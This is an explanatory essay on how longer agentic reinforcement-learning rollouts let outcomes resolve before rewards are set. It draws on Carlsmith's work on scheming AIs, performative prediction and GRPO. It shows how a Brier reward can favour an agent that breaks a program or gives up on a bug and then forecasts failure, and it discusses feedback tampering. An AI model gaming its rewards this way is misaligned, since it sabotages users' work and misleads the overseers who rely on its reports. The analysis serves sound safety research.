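# Longer training episodes for AI agents and the outcomes that resolve inside them

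## Episodes, rewards and predictions that can affect their outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning after a first phase in which the model learns to continue text. In early work, each attempt was mostly a single written answer. Increasingly, the model attempts a job that takes many steps and changes things along the way, such as repairing a program or tracking down a fact on the web.

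If a grader scores a forecast as soon as the model writes it, the model has no time to affect the event before the score arrives. But when the model keeps working for hours before it is scored, with tools that change files and services, some of the events it made predictions about will have happened by then, and it may have affected them.

### From prompt to update

A round of training begins with a prompt, the text that sets the task. The model then produces a rollout, which is one complete run on the task, from the prompt to the last thing the model does. When the task is a question for a chatbot, the rollout is the answer. A grader then gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The grader can be a short program that compares a maths answer with the known solution, or a second neural network that estimates how much a person would like the text. The round ends with an update,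 a small change to the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. In the usual setup, as Wolfe describes it in *Agentic RL*, the training program samples several rollouts for each prompt, scores them, and then computes the update from the whole batch.

REINFORCE, an update rule from 1992, raises the probability of actions that lead to high total reward and lowers the probability of actions that lead to low reward (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). Rules of this kind are called policy gradients, where "policy" means a system's way of choosing actions. The rule uses the sampled actions and their rewards, but it doesn't use any information about why a reward was high. If a high reward came about in a way the developers never had in mind, the actions that preceded it still become more likely.

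### One answer, one score

The historical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contracted labelers wrote example answers for the system to imitate and ranked its own outputs, four to nine at a time. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The difference between two responses' numbers is the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first to the second, so a difference of zero means a 50% chance and a difference of one means about 73%. The reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with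 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the training environment as a "bandit", after the slot machine, which gives one payout per pull. The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. The training program also subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the model that imitated the contractors, but it computes that penalty from the same text. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, this is a decision problem with horizon T = 1. It has one state, the prompt, and one action, the response, so there is no later state in which the response could have consequences. The model learns to maximize the expected value of a single score.

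Suppose a customer asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model writes a letter, the reward model scores it, and the weights change. Nobody sends the letter, so the score can't reflect the landlord's actual reply. It may well reflect a guess about what the landlord would do, since labelers presumably prefer letters that look likely to work. The InstructGPT team had a similar problem early in the project, when they asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs. They stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would end up using the text.

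An answer could still affect later rewards through the labeler who read it, because OpenAI could collect new rankings of a newer model's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. But most of the rankings came from the earlier, imitation-trained models, and the labelers ranked text rather than its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tries to account for consequences by showing evaluators a simulated future before they judge, and it reports better results for users in three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Because that future is simulated, what later happens to a real user still doesn't affect the reward.

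### Work that changes things before the score

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks that take many turns. Each turn consists of one output from the model and one reply from the environment. The environment is whatever the model's tools act on.

In a typical coding task, the prompt contains a bug report, and the model gets a copy of the program to work on. It reads a file and runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It edits the file, runs the suite again, finds one test still failing, and edits once more. Its last output is a report that the bug is gone and all tests pass. The training program then runs its own tests and sets the reward, say 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

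In a stateful environment, the effects of an agent's actions persist, so an edit made to a file in the third turn is still there in the fourth. Statefulness is the main thing single-response training lacks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from Nebius AI, treats single-turn problems as a degenerate case of interaction in which the environment gives no feedback. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists other changes that arise once a model can use tools or hold a conversation: an action's effects on the outside world are not known in advance, the reward may come late, and some actions cannot be undone. Wolfe points out that in the training mathematics, the state of the task now includes both the text the model can see and the condition of the environment, which its tool calls have altered, and the reward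 can depend on both.

Zhang and colleagues divide a model's outputs into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions such as tool calls, which can change it. This distinction works well for a coding sandbox but less well when the environment includes a person, because text sent to a user can change what the user does next.

If the coding agent writes at turn four that its next edit will make the tests pass, the tests may well run before the reward arrives. The outcome then resolves, meaning that it is settled and someone could check the claim against it. The resolution window is the time between an output and the moment the trainer fixes its reward. This window lasts for the rest of the job for the coding agent, whereas for InstructGPT it lasted only as long as the reward model took to process an answer.

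The window is a length of time, not a number of turns. A developer could ask a model for a one-line forecast of next week's rainfall and score it a week later. That single response would have a seven-day window, though the model could do very little to affect the rainfall.

### Predictions that move their own outcome

Some predictions affect the events they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app predicts that a small country road is the fastest way home, hundreds of drivers take it, and the resulting traffic jam makes the prediction wrong. In other cases, the prediction makes itself true. Machine-learning researchers have called both effects performative prediction since Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea in a 2020 paper.

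Predictions that can affect their outcomes undermine the standard way of getting honest forecasts, which is to use a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), where lower is better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that honest reporting is guaranteed to score best only if the forecast has no effect on the event. When it does have an effect, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

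The navigation app can affect traffic only through drivers who read its output, but the coding agent can affect its test results directly. If the tests have an even chance of passing and the agent cannot change the code, its best average Brier score is 0.25, which it gets by predicting 50%. If it can change the code, it can predict 100%, fix the program and get a perfect score of 0. It can score just as well by predicting 0% and breaking the program. "Outcome influence" here means any effect of a model's outputs or actions on the event it is scored on predicting, whether people act on its forecast or the model acts itself.

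### Two meanings of "episode"

Whether training encourages outcome influence depends on how far after an action the reward can still pick up its effects. The usual word for that stretch is "episode", and it is ambiguous. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an “episode” (Section 2.2.1 of “Scheming AIs”)*, separates two senses. The larger report asks whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, and such a system would by definition care about things beyond the episode, so he needed to know where the episode stops. (In a later discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, Carlsmith added that the probability he gives for this concerns goal-directed models trained on diverse tasks with long horizons, the sort of training at issue here.)

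He uses "intuitive episode" to mean a natural-seeming unit that developers choose, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or a coding task, with reward given at the end. Their choice of unit doesn't establish anything about cause and effect.

The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively pushes the model to care about results. Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. The incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because no update in that run could have responded to anything that happened more than six months after an action. It may be far shorter, for instance if the reward for each task depends only on the ten minutes after the prompt. The maximum also shrinks for actions later in the run, to a few days for an action in late June.

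He uses "responded to" to mean ordinary causation. The model acts, the action leads to some number of gold coins, and the update then depends on how many coins there actually were. He excludes the case where a supervisor foresees the coins and rewards the model in advance. The simulated futures in *RLHS* do not lengthen the episode by that standard either, at least for real-world results.

The two senses of "episode" often coincide, because developers tend to choose units that end with a reward, reset the environment, and leave no obvious way for one run to affect the next. But they can differ. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. The developers call a day an episode, but if training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm,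 as experiments by Krueger and colleagues with simple agents had shown. Carlsmith says his own grasp of the details is hazy, and he warns readers against taking comfort from the label "episode".

Carlsmith defined the incentivized episode as a period such that we know "by definition" that training does not directly push the model to care about anything later. A commenter objected that this idea is confused, because no such period exists short of the whole training run. We know by definition only which events do the incentivizing, not what they incentivize. Developers could, for example, reward today whatever behaviour best indicates concern for next year or, if they had superb tools for reading a model's internals, reward signs of that concern directly. Every reward would then depend only on today's events, yet training would push strongly towards long-term goals. The commenter proposed "incentivizing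 episode" as a better name, and thought Carlsmith had relied on the definition when he gave reasons not to expect long-term goals to arise in training.

Nobody had replied to the comment by September 2025, but Carlsmith already concedes much of it in the post. He discusses a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit, and he accepts that it is more natural to say this training pushes directly towards the long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the updates never respond to the later profits themselves.

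The commenter seems right that a short window does not guarantee a model with short-term aims. Carlsmith himself says that a model that collects coins in ten-minute sessions could come to want coins for all time. But the objection does not refute the causal claim, which matters most for predictions. In this causal sense, the incentivized episode is the period after an action in which its consequences can affect the training update. If the trainer sets the reward today, the resulting update cannot favour the model for having steered an event that happens next month. It can if the event happens this afternoon and the trainer sets the reward tonight. So for any training setup, it matters which outcomes are settled before the trainer fixes the reward and whether the model can change them.

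## How an outcome inside the window enters the training update

Whether training can reward a model for influencing an event it has forecast depends partly on the order in which the model produces its output, the outcome resolves, and the trainer sets the reward.

### Three times and three conditions

Suppose a coding agent forecasts at 10:00 that a test suite will pass. The suite runs at 11:30, and the trainer fixes the reward at noon. The outcome resolves inside the two-hour window, and the agent has ninety minutes to change the code before the suite runs. If the agent also forecasts that customers will like next month's release, that outcome resolves outside the window.

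Training reinforces a model's influence on an outcome if three conditions hold. The outcome has to resolve before the trainer finalizes the reward. It has to be within the model's reach, meaning the states of the world that the model's outputs and tools can change. And the update has to credit the rollout that influenced the outcome, or the behaviour that influenced it won't become more likely.

Even with a long window, a model may have little ability to affect the outcomes that determine its reward. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a model's forecasts one evening and fills in the rewards the next. The model's only tool is a web search, and it has stopped acting by the time most of the day's events happen.

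The credit condition is easier to overlook. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take one point for itself or leave ten for the next day's agent. A plain policy gradient learns to take the point, as Krueger and colleagues found with simple agents. The gift raises the next day's reward, but the update then reinforces the next day's action rather than the gift. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and prefers the action with the higher estimate, ended up giving about 90% of the time with some settings. According to Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), this happens because an agent that usually gives also usually receives, so its estimate for giving comes to include gifts from the day before.

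Carlsmith is unsure about one variant of the policy-gradient case, in which the agent doesn't know whether it has received a gift and the update is stronger when the reward exceeds expectations. A proof about a different problem, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), suggests an answer. The paper considers agents that can corrupt their own feedback, for example by pressing a button that adds to their score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, pressing the button raises the score, so the update makes pressing more likely. In the paper's alternative, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for feedback on the other, and learns only about the one it asked about. Pressing the button still inflates the feedback, but the bonus is credited to an unrelated action. If the bonus is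 the same whichever action the agent asks about, it cancels out of the expected update.

Yesterday's gift is also a bonus that doesn't depend on what the agent does today, so on average it shouldn't favour either choice. This assumes that the agent draws each day's action afresh from an unchanged policy. It would fail if yesterday's run left notes that affected today's choice.

Within a single rollout, the credit condition usually holds without anyone arranging it. If the trainer gives one reward to the whole rollout, a high reward makes the forecast, the code edits and everything else in it more likely. It doesn't matter much whether the agent forecasts a pass before or after repairing the program.

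### What a Brier reward favours

The derivation below is new here, but it uses only the definition of the Brier score. Suppose the trainer sets the reward to minus the Brier score, so that zero is the best possible reward. The agent states a probability p, and the event has a true probability q. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − p)². If it doesn't, the reward is −p². Weighting these by their probabilities gives the expected reward:

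−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(p² − 2pq + q)

If the agent can't change q, its best forecast is p = q, which makes the rule proper. If it can change q while its forecast stays fixed, its expected reward changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1. The agent therefore gains by making the event more likely when p is above one half and less likely when p is below one half.

If a test suite has a 70% chance of passing, an agent that honestly forecasts 0.7 gets an average reward of −0.21. If the agent spends a few more turns on the code and raises the chance of a pass to 95%, its average reward rises to −0.11 with the forecast still at 0.7. If it expects to do the extra work, it can forecast 0.95 instead, and the average is −0.0475. The total gain is 0.1625, so influencing the outcome increases the agent's overall reward if it loses less than that elsewhere, say through a penalty for long rollouts or lower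 reward on another part of the task.

In this case the influence is good work, and the developer would welcome it. But an agent that damages the program until the suite has only a 5% chance of passing, and forecasts 0.05, also averages −0.0475. Damaging a program is usually easier than repairing it, and giving up is easier still. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of fixing the bug if it tries. Trying and honestly forecasting 0.2 scores −0.16 on average, whereas leaving the bug alone and forecasting 0 gets a perfect score of 0.

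Coding agents normally also get a bonus for passing the tests. If the bonus is w, the slope becomes 2p − 1 + w. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent with the hard bug averages −0.06 by trying, so it still does better by giving up. With a bonus of 1, it averages 0.04 by trying, and the slope is never negative, so no agent can gain by making a pass less likely.

A different proper scoring rule wouldn't remove the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a result from Gneiting and Raftery (2007), which implies that the expected score under any proper rule is G(p) + g(p)(q − p), where p is the forecast, q is the event's probability, G is a convex function and g is its slope. For a fixed forecast, this is a straight line in q with slope g(p). For the Brier reward, g(p) = 2p − 1. If the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest forecast gets the best expected score, then g always increases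 with p and can be zero for at most one forecast. At every other forecast, the agent can raise its expected score by changing the event's probability. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, g(p) is the log odds of the forecast. Its size grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0 or 1, while the Brier slope never exceeds 1 in size.

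A developer can choose which outcome the agent gains from. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this problem for prediction markets, where people profit by forecasting correctly. They point out that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may give employees a reason to sabotage the launch. They worked out which proper scoring rules give forecasters no incentive to take actions the organiser would not want. In the coding example, the bonus of 1 for a pass has this effect. The rule stays proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, and the agent no longer has any reason to break the program.

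### Influence through the forecast itself

The coding agent influences the outcome through its actions after forecasting, while the navigation app influences it through the forecast itself. These two kinds of influence have different consequences for honesty.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models influence like the navigation app's by letting the true probability move a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. If α is above zero, the honest forecast does not maximize expected reward under any strictly proper rule, except when the original probability p is one half or the event was certain from the start. For the quadratic rule, which is the Brier reward, the slope of the expected reward at the honest forecast is α(2p − 1), which is α times the slope from the previous derivation.

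Suppose the original probability is 70% and α is 0.2. Under Chan's formula, with no penalty for misreporting, the best forecast is about 77%. Announcing 77% raises the true probability to about 71%, so the forecast is still more than five points too high. Chan also considers audits that penalise misreporting. Larger penalties bring the best forecast closer to the original probability, but no penalty, however large, makes the two equal, because the expected penalty for a very small misreport is smaller than the gain. If extreme forecasts instead push the true probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain, the best forecast is too close to 50%.

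An agent can influence an outcome through its later actions without making any such error. If it forecasts a 0.95 chance of an outcome and then brings that outcome about, its forecast was accurate. A developer who checks whether the agent's 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time will find nothing wrong. Nor will a check of this kind find anything wrong with an agent that forecasts 0.05 and then damages the program.

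The training rule also affects whether a model learns to influence events through its forecasts. One option, which Oesterheld and colleagues analyse in an appendix, is to treat the outcome as given and move the stated probability, p, towards it. Under a Brier reward, the average adjustment is proportional to q − p, where q is the event's actual probability, so it stops when the forecast is honest. This calculation ignores the forecast's effect on q. A policy gradient, by contrast, reinforces whatever forecast scored well, even if it scored well because it changed the event.

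A language model usually writes its forecast as sampled text, and reinforcement learning on that text generally uses a policy gradient, so this protection would not come by default. It can also fail if a developer tries several training setups and keeps the one with the best accumulated score, because that choice selects for influence. Even when it works, the protection would cover only the forecast. The agent still samples its edits and tool calls, and a reward for the whole rollout credits those too.

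### Separate copies and one shared world

Many training programs for agents compare each rollout with others on the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get its group-relative advantage. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The update under GRPO depends heavily on whether the rollouts in a group can affect each other's outcomes. The comparison below is derived here for the simplest case, a group of two with no further rescaling of the rewards.

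Call the rewards R₁ and R₂. The advantage of rollout 1 is R₁ − (R₁ + R₂)/2, which equals (R₁ − R₂)/2.

Suppose first that each rollout works on its own sandbox copy of the program. When rollout 1 repairs its copy, the tests on the other copy don't change, so R₂ doesn't either. The advantage of rollout 1 therefore changes with its own probability of a pass at a rate of (2p₁ − 1)/2. This is half the earlier Brier slope, because the reward of rollout 1 has a weight of one half in the average that the trainer subtracts. In a group of eight, the rate would be seven eighths of the slope.

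Now suppose both rollouts share a single outcome. Each forecasts whether a live website will be up at noon, and each has tools that can affect it. If rollout 1 makes the site more reliable, R₁ changes at a rate of 2p₁ − 1 and R₂ at a rate of 2p₂ − 1. Rollout 1's reward relative to the average therefore changes at half the difference, p₁ − p₂, which is zero when the forecasts agree. If both rollouts said 70%, for example, both scores and their average rise by the same amount when the site stays up, so the training update doesn't distinguish rollout 1, which improved the site, from rollout 2, which did nothing.

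| Forecast of rollout 1 | Forecast of rollout 2 | Credit for raising q, separate copies | Credit for raising q, one shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

As the table shows, sharing an outcome can also reverse the incentive. When rollout 1 forecasts 0.3 and the other rollout forecasts 0.1, rollout 1 gains if the event happens, even though it forecast that the event was unlikely, because the other forecast then scores even worse. Its incentive depends on whether its forecast is higher or lower than the other one, not on whether it is above one half.

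In policy gradient methods, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update as long as the baseline is independent of the action being evaluated. The group average meets this requirement (apart from the factor of one half) when the rollouts have separate copies, but not when they share an outcome, because rollout 1's actions then change rollout 2's reward.

The closest published result is in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), where a decision-maker asks several agents what would happen under each available action and then picks one. An agent scored alone has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards the most predictable action. Hudson gives each agent its own score minus the average score of the others, which has the same form as the group-relative advantage up to a constant factor. Any gain from shifting the outcome is then "exactly offset" by the gains of the other agents.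 In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the outcome, and the training could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

But Hudson's main theorems assume that every agent knows the true probabilities for each action. Rollouts that act on a live website lack information about what the others are about to do. Suppose both would honestly forecast 0.7, but rollout 1 plans to raise the probability to 0.95 and forecasts 0.95, while rollout 2 still forecasts 0.7. The expected rewards are −0.0475 and −0.11, so rollout 1 has an advantage of about 0.031. If each rollout had acted on a separate copy of the website, the advantage would have been about 0.081. Sharing the outcome weakens the incentive here but doesn't remove it, because only rollout 1's forecast accounts for its planned action.

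Rescaling can undo much of that. Many implementations of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of two, this turns every nonzero advantage into +1 or −1. If rollout 1 forecasts 0.71 and rollout 2 forecasts 0.70, rollout 1 gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. If the event has probability q, rollout 1's expected advantage is 2q − 1, which changes with q at a rate of 2 however small the gap between the forecasts. The incentive to influence the event disappears only if the forecasts are equal. So when Han and colleagues score four forecasts per question against one real event, the shared outcome alone doesn't determine how much credit a rollout would get for influencing that event.

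### Finding the behaviour

All these slopes describe an incentive that a model may never act on. Uesato and colleagues make the same distinction for tampering, which they say depends on both the system's incentives and its capability. They also distinguish the direction in which each update pushes a system from the behaviour it would eventually settle into, which they define by setting exploration aside. In practice, exploration can determine whether a model learns to act on an incentive, because a policy gradient can only reinforce behaviour that the model has already produced in some rollout.

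Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains some elaborate way of influencing an outcome, and a training run consists of eight rollouts on each of 500 tasks, or 4,000 in total. The chance that none of them contains the behaviour is about two in three, and in that case the reward for it has no effect, whatever its size. If the behaviour does appear, the update makes it more likely, so later rollouts may contain it more often.

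The coding agent has a much easier search. It already tries to repair the program in most rollouts, and an unreliable agent will sometimes abandon a difficult bug by accident after a pessimistic forecast. If the forecast was low and the tests failed, the Brier reward is high whether or not the agent planned to give up, and the update makes both the pessimism and the giving up more likely.

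## How long training rollouts have become

Longer rollouts give more outcomes time to resolve before the trainer assigns the reward. In 2022, a rollout was usually one short answer. By 2026, some developers trained on rollouts that lasted hours, although many published set-ups still stopped after 50 to 100 turns.

### Tokens, turns and hours

The length of a rollout can be measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, or clock time. Clock time determines which outcomes can resolve before the reward. The number of turns determines how often the model can check on an outcome and act again. The number of tokens mostly determines the cost and whether the run fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

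A run can be long by one of these measures and short by another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the number of steps a task needs, the size of the context window and the persistence of memory as logically independent, and argues that the label "long-horizon" hides the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two external changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The same paper notes that a run may be long just because the agent failed repeatedly, which can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

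Episodes with many turns do not necessarily take long. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 30 to 50 turns for software repair, 5 to 30 for a simulated web shop and fewer than five for maths with tools. When they trained a small model on software repair, an average training step took 366 seconds, including starting the sandboxes, running the agents and updating the weights. A forecast about a test suite can resolve in that time, but very few forecasts about events outside the sandbox will.

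### From long answers to long runs

InstructGPT's context window held 2,048 tokens, including the prompt. In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk, Ross Taylor, who worked on Meta's Llama models, says his team tried to improve Llama 2's reasoning with reinforcement learning, but its window of about 4,000 tokens left little room for extended reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero on answers of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit it later doubled, and Moonshot AI reported a limit of 128,000 for Kimi k1.5. In the nearly three years between InstructGPT and Kimi k1.5, the largest of these limits doubled about every six months.

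These were still single responses, mostly to problems with checkable answers. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a response of 128,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. Many test suites could finish in that time, but a model without tools couldn't affect their results, however long its response was.

Agent developers then used the available context for multiple turns. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a software-repair agent with at most 50 turns per rollout, and the average number of turns rose from 18 to 25 during training. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 turns, but its limit of 131,072 tokens is about the same as Kimi k1.5's. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a smaller budget of tool calls at first and raises it to 75 turns as the agent improves, because early agents mostly waste the extra turns.

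The longest runs come from two other projects. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.8, one of Alibaba's flagship models, at 700,000 tokens per rollout. They say such runs last hours and involve hundreds of interactions. Their token totals for such runs count text again each time the model rereads it, so the 700,000 figure may not be comparable with a context limit. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) let an agent work for up to six hours before scoring it.

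Limits are often tighter in training than in evaluation. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows 60 turns in training and 150 in evaluation. Long rollouts take more compute in training because each update needs several rollouts per task, whereas the evaluation makes one attempt per task. The table lists training and evaluation limits separately, and a dash marks a missing figure.

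| Date | Set-up | Tokens in training | Turns in training | Clock time in training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | 2,048 | 1 | – | – |
| 2023 | Llama 2 reasoning experiments | about 4,000 | 1 | – | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32,768, later 65,536 | 1 | – | – |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | 128,000 | 1 | – | – |
| November 2025 | SkyRL-Agent, Cao and colleagues | 32,000 | 50 | – | 40,000 tokens, 100 turns |
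| 2026 | KLong, Liu and colleagues | split to fit the window | – | 2, 4, then 6 hours | runs averaged 8.9 hours before reinforcement learning |
| July 2026 | RollArt on software repair, Gao and colleagues | 32,000 | 30–50 (typical) | about 6 minutes for a whole training step | – |
| September 2026 | QwenGyre, Wang and colleagues | 700,000 per rollout | hundreds | hours | – |
| October 2026 | *Long-MDR* | – | raised to 75 | – | – |
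| October 2026 | *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | 65,536 | 60 | – | 131,072 tokens, 150 turns |
| October 2026 | Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues | 131,072 | 100 | – | same as in training |

When an agent runs longer in evaluation than it ever did in training, no reward has shaped its behaviour in the extra time. That behaviour depends on how well the agent generalizes from shorter runs.

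Developers also differ in how they treat a rollout that hits its limit. The Arctic-SWE team gives it a reward of zero. In SkyRL-Agent, Cao and colleagues count its reward when they compute the advantages of the other rollouts but leave the rollout itself out of the weight update, so training neither encourages nor discourages a forecast that the agent wrote early in an unfinished run. Wang and colleagues score whatever work the agent has finished. If a developer combined the Arctic-SWE rule with a reward of minus the Brier score, an agent with a poor forecast could gain by continuing until it hit the limit, because zero is the best possible forecasting reward.

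### KLong's twelve-hour tasks

KLong is an open agent with 106 billion parameters whose main task is to reproduce machine-learning papers. It reads a paper, writes code and runs experiments in a sandbox. A judge model then scores the code against a rubric, which is a tree of criteria. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and Liu and colleagues considered that too long for reinforcement learning on the whole attempt.

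KLong's training began with imitation. The team collected papers from major conferences and had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, try to reproduce them. This produced thousands of long runs, which the team filtered by quality and by the judge's score. The runs were too long for KLong's context window, so the team cut each one into overlapping pieces. Every piece starts with the task and the paper, followed by part of the run.

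After this supervised fine-tuning, KLong's average run on PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing research papers, rose from 114.9 turns to 732.7 and from 1.52 hours to 8.88. Its score rose from 38.63 to 55.92. These changes came before any reinforcement learning, so the increase in turns is not evidence that rewards teach models to work for longer.

Outcomes also affected the imitation stage, because the team kept runs partly for their judged scores. What happened late in a run therefore affected whether KLong learned to copy its beginning. If Claude wrote a prediction in the first hour and its later work made the prediction true, a good final score would have made KLong more likely to imitate both. Later consequences thus affected the update in Carlsmith's causal sense, although Claude produced them rather than KLong.

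Reinforcement learning followed in stages, with timeouts of two, four and then six hours. At the timeout, the system stops the agent and the judge scores the code. The average score rose to 57.29, then 58.65, then 62.59. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the longer timeouts, but each stage also seems to have built on the training before it, so their comparison can't separate the effect of longer rollouts from that of more training. Even the longest timeout was shorter than the 8.88 hours the agent had averaged in evaluation before reinforcement learning. The rewards could therefore reflect at most the first six hours of work on a paper.

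For each update, the team again cuts every rollout into overlapping pieces, gives each piece a judged reward, and compares that reward with the average for all pieces from rollouts on the same task. The published formula has a separate reward symbol for each piece but doesn't specify whether all pieces of one rollout share a score. They probably do, since the judge scores the replicated code. In that case, the reward for a prediction written in the first hour depends on the state of the code at the timeout, up to six hours later. If the judge instead scored the code at the end of each piece, the reward would depend on the code at that point. In both cases, the formula counts turns in the overlaps twice.

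### Partial rollouts

Most of KLong's rollouts started together and hit the time limit together, so the judge received a lot of code at once while the machines that run the agent sat idle. Liu and colleagues now start rollouts for the next round while the judge is still working, and carry unfinished ones, which engineers call partial rollouts, over into that round.

If the weights change between rounds, one version of the model writes the start of a rollout and a newer version writes the end. A single reward then applies to both. The early version may get credit for a prediction that came true only because the later version was better at the task.

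Carrying a rollout over also lengthens the resolution window, which includes the time the rollout spends waiting and the time the finished code spends in the judge's queue. The window can therefore be longer than the agent's working time. Little happens inside a paused sandbox while the agent waits, but an outside event that the agent has forecast may happen during that time.

### Asynchronous training

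In synchronous training, the agents wait while the trainer updates the weights, and the trainer waits for the slowest agent to finish. In asynchronous training, the agents keep working during updates and the trainer doesn't wait for the slowest one, so the rollouts it receives may come from models several updates old.

Old rollouts are less reliable evidence about the current model, so developers limit their age. Arctic-SWE drops any rollout more than four updates old. An update took 22 minutes at first. The team then balanced the load between its machines, which cut this to 11.6 minutes and reduced the rollouts dropped for age from 27 per update to 0.8. Four updates at the faster rate take about 46 minutes, so the age rule acts as a rough time limit, in addition to the published caps on turns and tokens. It removes slow rollouts more often than fast ones, and an outcome that takes two hours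 to resolve would have almost no chance of affecting the reward.

In her part of the AI Engineer talk, Chengxi Taylor says that General Reasoning, a company that trains agents, normally accepts a delay of up to eight updates. She says that if rollouts took weeks, the trainer would have to stop and wait for them.

Developers also adjust the weight of each token in an old rollout. They multiply its contribution to the update by the probability that the current model would write that token, divided by the probability the older model gave it. If the current model is half as likely as the older one to write a particular token in a forecast, that token counts half as much. The Arctic-SWE team caps this ratio at 2.

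The correction is incomplete because the text and tool results before each token still come from the older model's choices. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the remaining error. The limit grows with the square of the rollout's length, multiplied by the average difference between the old and new models, so doubling the length quadruples the limit if the average difference stays the same. The actual error may be much smaller, but the result gives developers a reason to distrust long rollouts from old models. Hu and colleagues discard whole rollouts when the difference gets too large.

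Their method also has a consequence for predictions that they do not discuss. GRPO has to wait for several rollouts on the same task, so they use one rollout per task and subtract the average reward across a batch of different tasks. As the previous section showed, when two rollouts share a real outcome and make the same forecast, subtracting their average reward cancels the incentive to influence that outcome. In a batch of 128 unrelated tasks, no other rollout shares the outcome, so a developer who adopts this method for speed would lose that protection and leave the incentive at 127/128 of the full Brier slope.

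### Compaction

A run that fills the context window can continue if the agent replaces most of its history with a summary, a step called compaction. The model no longer sees its earlier outputs, but it may still get credit for them.

Wang and colleagues treat each stretch between compactions as a separate training example, and each selected example gets the advantage of the whole run. *ECHO* (2026) divides a rollout into segments only for bookkeeping and applies a single rollout-level advantage to all of them. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates apps through their screens, splits rollouts into single turns, and each turn inherits the advantage of its rollout. In all of these systems, training can reinforce an early forecast because of something that happened long after the forecast left the context window.

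To control costs, however, QwenGyre trains on a limited number of stretches per run and chooses them by role, for example giving the main agent priority over its helpers. If it leaves out the stretch containing the forecast, the forecast does not affect the update, no matter how well it scored.

Compaction can also prevent an agent from deliberately working to make its own forecast come true, if the summary leaves the forecast out. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train research agents while keeping only the question, the agent's first plan and its last few turns of reasoning. A forecast in the first plan would remain visible throughout the run, but one from the middle would soon disappear. Training could still reward both the forecast and the later work, since the update doesn't require the agent to remember why it did something.

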